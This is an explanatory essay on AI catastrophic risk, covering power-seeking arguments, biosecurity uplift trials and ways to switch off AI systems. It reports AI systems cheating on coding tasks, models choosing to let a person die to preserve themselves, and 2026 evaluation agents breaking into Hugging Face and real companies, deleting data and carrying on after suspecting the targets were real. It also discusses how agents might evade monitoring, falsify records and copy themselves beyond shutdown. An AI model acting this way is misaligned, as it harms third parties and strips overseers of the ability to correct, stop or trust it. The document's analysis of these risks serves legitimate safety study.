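Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, replied in the 2019 debate that an AI system could act against people without having instincts. His example is a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. If there is a probability *p* that a person will switch it off on the way, its chance of success is 1 − *p*. If it can disable that person without losing any reward, its chance rises to 1. Disabling the person is therefore the best plan whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a wish to survive.

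LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine such a bare goal, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. The arithmetic partly supports him. If the robot treats harming the person as being as bad as losing *c* cups of coffee, it will leave the person alone whenever *c* is greater than *p*, the probability that the person interferes. If that probability is 1%, a penalty of a fiftieth of a cup is enough.

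But designers need a suitable penalty for every kind of harm, including the kinds they haven't thought of. LeCun expects them to add whatever they missed. He pointed out that Facebook, where he ran AI research, had stopped maximizing clicks some years earlier. Russell took the same case as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both are right about Facebook, which could correct its mistake because the mistake wasn't fatal and the software did nothing to prevent the correction. A superintelligence with the wrong objective might do fatal harm or prevent people from correcting it.

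LeCun's argument also fits the AI he would like to build better than the AI that companies sell. A designer can write a penalty into an explicit objective, but not directly into a language model's goals. The model's safeguards mostly come from more training, the same process that might have given it the wrong goals. LeCun (2024) seems to see this problem, since he has called for systems that are safe by design rather than by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

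Zador also objected that killing everyone is rarely the best plan. A robot weaker than humanity would risk retaliation, and an all-powerful one could put a shield around its off switch. This is a good reply to the idea that AI would kill people in self-defence, but a weaker reply to the worry that people would die because an AI had taken the resources they need to survive.

### Useful is not the same as worth a catastrophe

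Some philosophers accept that power would be useful to an AI but deny that this is much reason to expect it to act against people. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI could also be misaligned without being dangerous, for instance if it valued green tea a little too highly. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to care very little about people, or care so much about something else that its concern for people hardly counted.

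Thorstad draws on another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, who argues that nobody can show that AI will seek power in a harmful way without assuming a lot about its goals. Gallow agrees that a superintelligence may tend to keep its options open. But getting rid of people could reduce its options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad also uses the counting argument's own method to challenge it. In the example with ten outcomes, replacing the single outcome with a hundred harmless ones, such as different ways of counting sheep, means that about 92% of randomly chosen goals favour counting sheep. Either adding harmless outcomes is a very easy cure for dangerous AI or, as Thorstad finds more plausible, counting outcomes is a poor guide to what a real agent will do.

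Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence against Gallow and Thorstad. He also mentions Nate Sharadin, who is sceptical of such arguments in general. Tarsney proves that, on several definitions of power, agents with random goals are more likely than not to choose greater power. But he also proves that it is not always possible to say which of two options gives an agent more power. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving about 8% for each of the rest.

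| What the agent cares about | Success if it rules one outcome out | Success if it makes one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding one terrible outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Getting one wonderful outcome | 11% | 25% |

The agent's choice depends on its goals, so the usefulness of power isn't enough to predict it. Its goals matter less if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything helps with almost any goal. Tarsney thinks most such agents would have an incentive to seek power, unless the drawbacks were too great or they already expected to achieve their goals. The usefulness of power would predict an agent's choice much less well if the agent faced many strong competitors.

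If he is right, an AI's motive for acting against people depends partly on how easily people could stop it. Even a badly misaligned AI has some reason to cooperate when society is hard to take over, and an AI that might otherwise have settled for less is more likely to attempt a takeover when society is weak.

### What current models show about goals

Tarsney does not assume that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Their goals will come from training. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to compare training with evolution. All three founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer. Evolution can only change genes, which contain nothing of what a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every number in the model directly. They think training is more like an upbringing.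 A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Kraus adds that engineers can pause training to run tests and make changes, which nobody did with evolution. These are good reasons to expect training to come closer to its target than evolution did, but not to expect it to hit the target exactly, since many children don't turn out as their parents hoped.

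Today's models at least understand what people want. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives tumours to everyone alive so that it can test more treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, now an old model, which rejected it and gave the right moral reasons. But models do not always do what they know people want.

In an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which regularly cheated on coding tasks. Later models also cheat, in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs depending on the model, according to figures the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares on a limited point, since an agent that cheats pursues something close to what its users wanted, such as a task that looks finished, instead of one that is. But Barnett and colleagues point out that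 developers have made language models far more controllable by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. The same process may well work on cheating.

Cheating on a task is also very different from killing people. An agent that cheats is taking a shortcut to finish a task it was given, and it probably has no aim beyond that. To kill people on a large scale, it would need an aim that lasted well beyond the task, that people obstructed, and that it valued more than their lives, and cheating rates don't measure whether agents have such an aim.

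Yudkowsky and Soares also list chatbots that flattered their users or encouraged their delusions, and a version of the chatbot Grok that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare, and human-like rather than alien. The likeness to humans is not very comforting, because powerful people have committed genocide. But it weakens the case for extinction in particular, since an AI with human-like motives would probably want some people around.

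The example on the list that comes closest to killing is an Anthropic experiment in which several models chose to let a person die, or to kill them, to preserve themselves. Their safety training had not ruled out a lethal choice. But the researchers invented the situation, and sacrificing one person to stay in operation is very different from planning to kill everyone.

Barnett and colleagues think the lack of such plans is some evidence against hostile goals. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations that training never covered, and they hardly ever catch it plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendliness is weak evidence about a model's real goals, because companies train models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of trying to poison the office. MIRI itself expects the first AI systems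 that try to deceive their testers to be bad at it. If so, the fact that people have rarely found plots is fairly good evidence about the models used so far, but much weaker evidence about successors that are better at deception.

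## How far is it from a dangerous capability to mass harm?

An AI system that knows a great deal about viruses, or is very good at breaking into computers, has a dangerous capability. That alone kills nobody. Before many people die, six more things have to be in place:

1. An actor with intent. A person, a group or an AI system has to want mass harm, and go on wanting it through months of work.
2. Access. The actor needs a capable AI system that will help, and a way to reach the target.
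3. Materials, such as equipment, supplies, computers and money.
4. Practical skill, which includes noticing that something has gone wrong and fixing it.
5. Scale. The harm has to spread or repeat, because most attacks stay small.
6. Defences that fail, from police work and software updates to hospitals and vaccines.

How much AI helps attackers depends on whether they mostly lack knowledge, which AI clearly has, or something else. If nine in ten would-be attackers can already find the information they need, giving it to all of them makes success at most about 11% more likely. If only one in a hundred has the practical skill, an AI that supplied it to everyone could make success up to a hundred times more likely.

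### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had most of this list in the early 1990s. It had thousands of followers, some of them graduate scientists, its own laboratories, and a fortune estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the apocalypse was near. The police barely interfered with the cult for years.

The cult worked on biological weapons for several years and released them in public several times, with no known deaths. In at least one attack it seems to have spread a strain that could not make people ill. Its chemical weapons injured thousands of people and killed eight in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, far fewer than the cult had hoped to kill.

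Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed imprisoned cult members for their study *Aum Shinrikyo* and traced many of these failures to a lack of practical know-how. Written instructions leave out much of what an experienced worker has learned by doing, and the cult gave important jobs to trusted believers who lacked the right training. It also prepared the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid.

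Money, intent and some scientific education were therefore not enough. But Aum had no patient expert to consult at any hour, and many people fear AI could become one. Such an expert might have explained why the cult's weapons didn't work. It is less clear that advice would have fixed the problems of a secretive leadership that kept promoting the wrong people.

### Why a test score is not uplift

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools. If 5% of people succeed with a search engine alone and 10% succeed with both a search engine and AI, the AI has doubled their chances.

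A model's score on a virology exam doesn't measure how close the model is to enabling mass harm, because an attack depends on a person who has to know what to ask, spot the wrong answers and carry out the right ones by hand. The exam also has no comparison group, so it can't show how much that person would have learned from textbooks and videos. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, distinguishes between knowledge tests, tests of applied research tasks, and studies of what people can do with AI's help. Only the studies with people directly measure uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what they could do without it, but these studies are slow and expensive, so they tend to describe models that companies have already replaced.

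### The 2026 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

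The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose supplies from a list that included useless ones. The people who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

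AI did seem to help with partial progress. The group with AI had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In one task, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.7 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

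The trial is good evidence that AI in mid-2025 could not turn an ordinary novice into a competent virologist within two months. But only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, which makes it poor evidence that AI made no difference.

The participants' experience helps explain the result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often made errors in a task that required precise designs, and novices would have struggled to spot the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more.

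The trial gave these students a laboratory and supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But an attacker might be better trained. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Aum's scientists were closer to that group than most of the trial's participants.

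### What newer models add

The review also describes a 2026 study of biological tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This large difference from the laboratory trial fits the idea that AI helps much more with thinking than with handwork. It also suggests that a lack of practical skill will hold attackers back more as the knowledge becomes easier to get.

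In November the AI company Reflection described a later trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company had 20 novices plan how to make a dangerous virus, without any laboratory work, to check whether its new model, Beam, helped them more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model already available. The result was not statistically significant, and one unusual participant affected the averages. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

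The comparison does not justify that conclusion. Two models could both be very helpful and still show no difference from each other. The conclusion would hold if all the plans were poor by some absolute standard, but a trial of 20 people could not establish that for novices in general. Comparing each new model with the last one can also miss gradual gains. If ten successive models each helped 7% more than the one before, the help would nearly double, but a trial of this size would not detect any of the steps. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and these trials should be more informative.

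### AI agents in other companies' systems

A cyberattack needs no laboratory, and in 2026 several AI systems carried out real ones without anybody ordering them to attack the victims.

In July OpenAI tested how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. It had relaxed its usual safeguards for the test but meant to keep the models off the internet. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They turned a shared piece of company software into a message board, used it to trade discoveries and divide up the work, and found a way onto the internet.

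From 10 July the agents used login details they had found online and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face in search of the answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Some noted in their reasoning that this was probably unauthorised, but went ahead. Agents also took full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. Most of them already had the correct answers but wrongly believed that the grading software would not accept them, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

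OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including freely downloadable ones, to have similar abilities soon. It also found that the agents' persistence on impossible tasks caused much of the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI first disclosed the break-in, it argued that models this capable could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do.

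Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in September. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left that access open.

| Claude model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took login details, reached several hundred rows of data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real and carried on |
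| Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | The package registry removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | It decided that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no worse than the others |

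The victims' defences did poorly. Anthropic managed to reach two of the first three organisations before publishing its findings, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The models had mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

In July, Anthropic thought these were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September after a longer investigation. It now thinks the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue and were reckless about the harm they might do. Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might hurt someone, but it hardly changed its behaviour and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model that had stopped by itself kept attacking in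 most of its reruns, so its earlier restraint was partly luck. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

The other leading companies had similar cases. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta confirmed the same month that one of its models had broken into another company during testing, according to CNN. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems, The Indian Express reported.

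McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, thinks these were mainly failures of containment and that basic security measures still decide the outcome. He is at least partly right. Anthropic also believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. But sealing dangerous software inside a test environment is itself a basic security measure, and some of the world's best-funded AI companies got it wrong.

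The known damage was stolen credentials, some exposed or deleted data, and a lot of repair work. None of the companies reported an injury. The agents had access and skill, but they showed no sign of trying to hurt anyone, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. Even a far more destructive cyberattack might not kill many people. NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate, with no confirmed deaths. To cause mass death, a cyberattack would have to disable services people need to survive, such as power and water, in many places and for longer than people could cope.

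### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October, many security experts expected AI to cause a much larger disaster. PHP is a programming language that runs roughly 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers noticed several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could see how to exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif found a way with help from AI. Two flaws that had been in PHP for more than a decade, now known as PHP2Shell, suddenly threatened most of the web.

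The researchers told the PHP Foundation, the small nonprofit that maintains the language. Over several months, they got fixes to the biggest web hosts in confidence, before the public release on 21 October. Many organisations then rushed to protect themselves. The British government took 32 of its services offline, mostly as a precaution (Dowling, 2026, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*). Japanese banks also went offline.

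By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). A day later, dozens of experts gave the same account in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) and said that most of the published attack methods worked only under ideal laboratory conditions.

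Some attacks succeeded. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Dream attributes to a Chinese group. The attackers started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls (devices that guard the edge of a network), narrowed it to 240 that suited their method, and broke into 24. They went further with only two of those, which seemed to belong to an organisation linked to the American government. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) reports that the firewalls' maker confirmed attacks on a small number of customers, and that the attacker had help from AI.

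This was serious espionage, but on a far smaller scale than the mass break-in people had feared. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, put the number of potentially affected systems on the open internet at more than 22.6 million, so the campaign had reached about one in a million of them. It had not compromised any WordPress sites, the most common kind of website. By 3 December the discussion had moved on to whether the industry had overreacted, the question Irei (2026) addresses in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

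It probably didn't overreact by much, because the precautions were part of the reason so little happened. Whittaker, who had himself expected a wave of mass hacks, gives much of the credit to the confidential distribution of fixes. He also thinks people were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. Amazon detected attacks from 17 October, four days before the public fix, so somebody had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, or their discoverers less honest, those four days could have mattered a great deal. Many older systems still have no fix.

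### Capability is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known general explanation for outcomes like this in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, roughly as electricity did. In their view, people who fear superintelligence confuse capability with power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. A system can be highly capable and still control nothing, and people decide how much control to give it.

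They think slow adoption gives society time. A new method has to become a product, and organisations then have to learn to use it and reorganise their work around it. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. People are slowest to adopt new technology where mistakes are dangerous, so an unreliable AI should fail at something unimportant long before anybody trusts it with a power grid.

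Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model that nobody can misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesman from a fraudster. They would put most of the defences outside the model, in email filters, secure software and controls on dangerous materials, and they point out that defenders can use AI too. The PHP case fits this view well, because researchers used AI to find the danger before most criminals did, and the defences that mattered were software updates and cautious administrators.

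The argument is most convincing for deliberate misuse with today's tools. It explains why the 2026 trial found so little and why Aum got so few results for its money. But it depends on people controlling how fast AI gains access to things.

### What if the agent does the work itself?

Adoption is slow because organisations test new tools, negotiate contracts and retrain staff. A criminal group or an agent acting on its own can skip most of these steps. The agents took control of Hugging Face's servers without anyone at OpenAI or Hugging Face deciding to give it to them.

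They also showed persistence and cooperation, which human attackers often lack and which could have helped Aum's weapons-makers. The Claude models in Anthropic's four incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package. It tried to get a phone number to register one, looked for money to pay for the number, failed, and found an email service that didn't ask for a number. OpenAI's agents offered each other expertise in exchange for help and divided the job by skill.

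This reply is strong when the whole attack takes place on computers. PHP2Shell was hard to use widely because each type of target needed its own version of the attack, but agents are good at writing many versions of a program. That obstacle may protect defenders less when the next set of flaws is found.

In biology, an agent would still need people or machines to do the physical work. It could hire people, deceive them, or use automated laboratories, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists among the concerns. Each option gives somebody a chance to notice. The 2026 trial tested AI as an adviser to novices, so it provides almost no evidence about an agent that runs the project and hires skilled people for separate parts of it. Such an agent would not have to rely on novices, who in the trial could not tell good advice from bad.

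### Biology is harder to patch

People can defend software much faster than they can defend themselves against a new disease. Once someone has written a fix, a web host can install it on thousands of machines within hours, and taking a website offline for a day is usually bearable.

Covid-19 vaccines show how long it can take to get from a design to a worldwide effect. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and researchers designed vaccines within weeks. Britain authorised the first fully tested one that December. It took until late 2021 for half of the world's people to receive a dose. Millions had died by then, even though this was by far the fastest vaccine effort in history. AI might shorten the design stage further, but trials, manufacturing and delivery took most of the time.

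Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for defences outside the model is therefore sound in biology too, but most of these defences must be in place before an attack, whereas software can be updated afterwards. Companies that make genetic material can check their customers and orders, and health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks. Cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks would help against many diseases, including new ones.

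A pathogen that spreads by itself also lets an attacker harm far more people than they could reach themselves. Aum had to carry its weapons to its victims, whereas somebody spreading a contagious disease would need to release it successfully only once. They would then have no control over whom it killed, which is one reason most armed groups have little interest in such weapons.

### What does a clean record prove?

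AI has not yet caused a catastrophe despite years of warnings, as critics can point out, but this is weak evidence about rare events. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Counting from ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, *n* is about four.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of four quiet years |
|---|---|
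| 0.01% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 50% | 6% |

Four years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 50%, but very little evidence against a yearly risk of 1%. Someone who started out thinking that yearly risks of 1% and 0.01% were equally likely would, after those four years, still give the higher figure a 49% chance. The record is also mostly evidence about the models that existed at the time, and the chatbots of 2023 could not have broken into Hugging Face.

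Smaller events are more informative. Attacks that kill ten people are much more common than attacks that kill thousands, so if AI began to give many people real help with weapons, small attacks and failed attempts would probably increase first, and governments can watch for that. The break-ins of 2026 were a similar warning about AI agents, and they came before anybody had died. A misaligned system hiding its aims might give no such warning.

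## What would switching off an AI system involve?

A trained AI model is a file of numbers. It produces words or actions only while a computer runs calculations on those numbers, so an AI system stops when its computers stop. Many people therefore respond to the prediction of extinction by asking why nobody would just unplug the machine. A kill switch, in the broad sense, is any way for people to halt a running AI system, from stopping one program to cutting the power to a building.

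The objection is right about most of the AI in use today. When a company runs a model on servers it controls, its staff know where the servers are and can stop the program, disconnect the network or turn off the machines. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, who calls a local switch "probably technically trivial" because "You literally unplug a cable". Vermeer thinks local action could be enough for the kinds of incident that have happened so far, but he says stopping an AI worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do". How hard a system is to switch off depends mostly on whether people know where it is running and can get at the machines.

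### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from 9 November, describes a local kill switch in unusual detail. Control Room is a central system that tracks the jobs in which OpenAI's researchers run a model, whether to train it, test it or process data. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

Other AI models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem, they raise an alarm or pause the job, depending on how serious it looks. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) attributes a delay of up to 35 seconds to a temporary store of permissions, and reports that OpenAI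 hopes to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room works again, just as lorry brakes lock when they lose air pressure.

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models got limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to have none. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. A 35-second halt after the acknowledgement would have ended the episode in less than 20 minutes.

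OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, also states that training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has got online anyway, the training job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The 35 seconds start only when a person or the monitoring system triggers the stop. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Its staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that a serious alert is a false alarm, and must otherwise pause the job. An hour could therefore pass before anyone orders the stop, about a hundred times as long as the halt itself.

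Control Room covers all OpenAI research jobs that use its most advanced models. OpenAI's public services run on a separate, more centralised system, and the company says it already has ways to take models offline there. Neither system controls computers that belong to other people. Halting the agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, would have left their code on its servers with no model to direct it, but somebody would still have had to find and remove it.

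### A ladder of six responses

Eran Kahana, a legal scholar at Stanford whom Hall also interviewed, prefers to think of a kill switch as an "ecosystem of actions" that stop or isolate an AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, arranges the main actions as a ladder. People would start at the first rung and move to the next only if it failed, because later rungs are generally less precise and cost more.

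| Rung | Who acts | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor what the system does | The developer, or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords and accounts | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
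| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised |
| 5. Force others to disconnect it from the internet | Network companies, internet exchanges and the owners of shared data centres | Many companies have to act, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut off grid electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

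Control Room belongs mainly on the third rung, but the monitoring belongs on the first. Colgan and colleagues see early signs of trouble on the first two rungs. In tests, AI agents have shown that they may be able to get around monitoring, and they have obtained and used accounts their operators didn't know about.

A single cause can defeat several of the six safeguards. Colgan and colleagues give the example of an AI that supplies false records, so that nobody concludes anything is wrong. Nobody would then try the other five safeguards, however well they worked. If there were a 2% chance of this happening, the six together would fail at least 2% of the time. By comparison, if each safeguard failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all six would fail only one time in a million.

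The calculation therefore depends heavily on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it. A capable system disposed to resist might look for the weakest safeguard, unlike an ordinary fault. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

### Cutting the power

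Colgan and colleagues look most closely at the last option, cutting the power. They think American officials would most want to do this in a moderate emergency, when a moderately dangerous system is running on machines that people can identify.

In their example, a medium-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking and runs it in rented space at a data centre. Over several weeks the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments. The model's developer can't switch the agent off, because the licence gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

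Even then, neither federal nor state officials could cut the power both quickly and legally. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically need a court order, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". They find that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their own products, but that duty would not by itself extend to machines that belong to someone else.

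Legal obstacles matter less for extinction than for less severe emergencies. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that a government that believed civilisation was at stake might quickly disregard legal obstacles. But an AI that could eventually threaten everyone might first look like a less severe emergency, and a slow legal process would then delay the response until the AI was harder to stop.

Even if the law were ignored, cutting grid power might not switch off a data centre, because engineers design data centres to survive a power cut. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes a line failure near Washington, after which data centres using 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup power in around 30 seconds. That is about the output of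 three large nuclear reactors, and twice the size of a similar event in 2024.

A utility may not be able to shut down a data centre by cutting off its grid power, because some data centres can generate their own electricity. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Other sites generate much of their own electricity all the time. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) describes dozens of temporary gas turbines that power the expansion of one of the world's largest AI data centres.

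Backup power is more likely to delay a shutdown than to prevent one. Diesel generators run out of fuel unless someone delivers more, and anyone who can get into the building can turn off the generators as well as the servers. Backup power is a serious obstacle mainly when the operator won't cooperate or when a delay of a few hours would matter.

### Finding the machines

Anyone who wants to enter the building where an AI system is running first has to find it. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre that is hard to hide. Running the finished model takes far less computing, so Colgan and colleagues expect the places that could run a dangerous system to be smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have produced it.

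A model consisting of a trillion numbers, each taking up one byte, would be a one-terabyte file. That fits in the memory of a single server with eight of the latest AI chips. Such a server uses about as much electricity as a dozen American homes, so it would be hard to detect from its power use.

An AI on a single server could also do only a small amount of work at once, whereas an AI trying to overpower humanity would probably use many thousands of chips. Most of the advanced chips are in large data centres with known owners. Shutting down those data centres might take away most of the AI's capacity to act, even if a few copies kept running elsewhere. To prevent a catastrophe, people might only have to shut down enough copies at first to keep the rest weak until they could find those too.

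This assumes that the AI does not spread faster than people can shut it down. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that can't quickly set themselves up again elsewhere. They warn that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and that a shutdown is unlikely to work if the agent moves faster than people can detect it and order one.

The phrase "almost any device" needs qualifying, because an agent usually consists of a large model and a much smaller program that passes instructions and results back and forth. The small program can run on a cheap laptop, but the model it relies on is usually in a data centre. If the model stops, the program has nothing to direct it. A large model can move only to machines with enough memory and computing power to run it, although smaller models need less.

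Whether people can shut down copies of an AI faster than they spread depends on how many new copies each one sets up before somebody shuts it down, much as an epidemic depends on how many people each patient infects. If there are 100 copies and each sets up half a new copy on average, the next rounds have 50, 25 and so on, and the spread ends after about 100 more. If each sets up two, there are more than 100,000 in the tenth round. Halving the time it takes to find a copy could therefore make the number of copies shrink instead of grow. The older models that Bengio and colleagues described could not reliably rent computers, so each copy would have set up few new ones.

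### Chips that need permission to run

People would not have to find the machines if the chips stopped by themselves. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a keep-alive signal from the authorities every minute and stop operating without it.

A keep-alive signal, which chips must keep receiving in order to run, is more reliable than a stop signal, which has to reach every chip. The authorities can stop the chips by no longer sending the keep-alive signal. Hiding a chip or cutting it off from the network would also stop it, because the signal could not get through.

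In its 2024 report *Secure, Governable Chips*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a related system in which a protected part of each chip would check that the chip had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. If not, it would block some or all of the chip's functions. The think tank was mainly concerned with national security, including rules about who may buy advanced chips. A licence that lasted for weeks could serve that purpose but would take too long to expire in an emergency. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI's Richard Ho has proposed building kill switches into whole clusters of AI hardware, along with equipment that detects abnormal behaviour.

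Few companies would have to change their products, because a handful design nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. But all of them, including the Chinese ones, would have to add the mechanism, or a dangerous system could run on chips without it.

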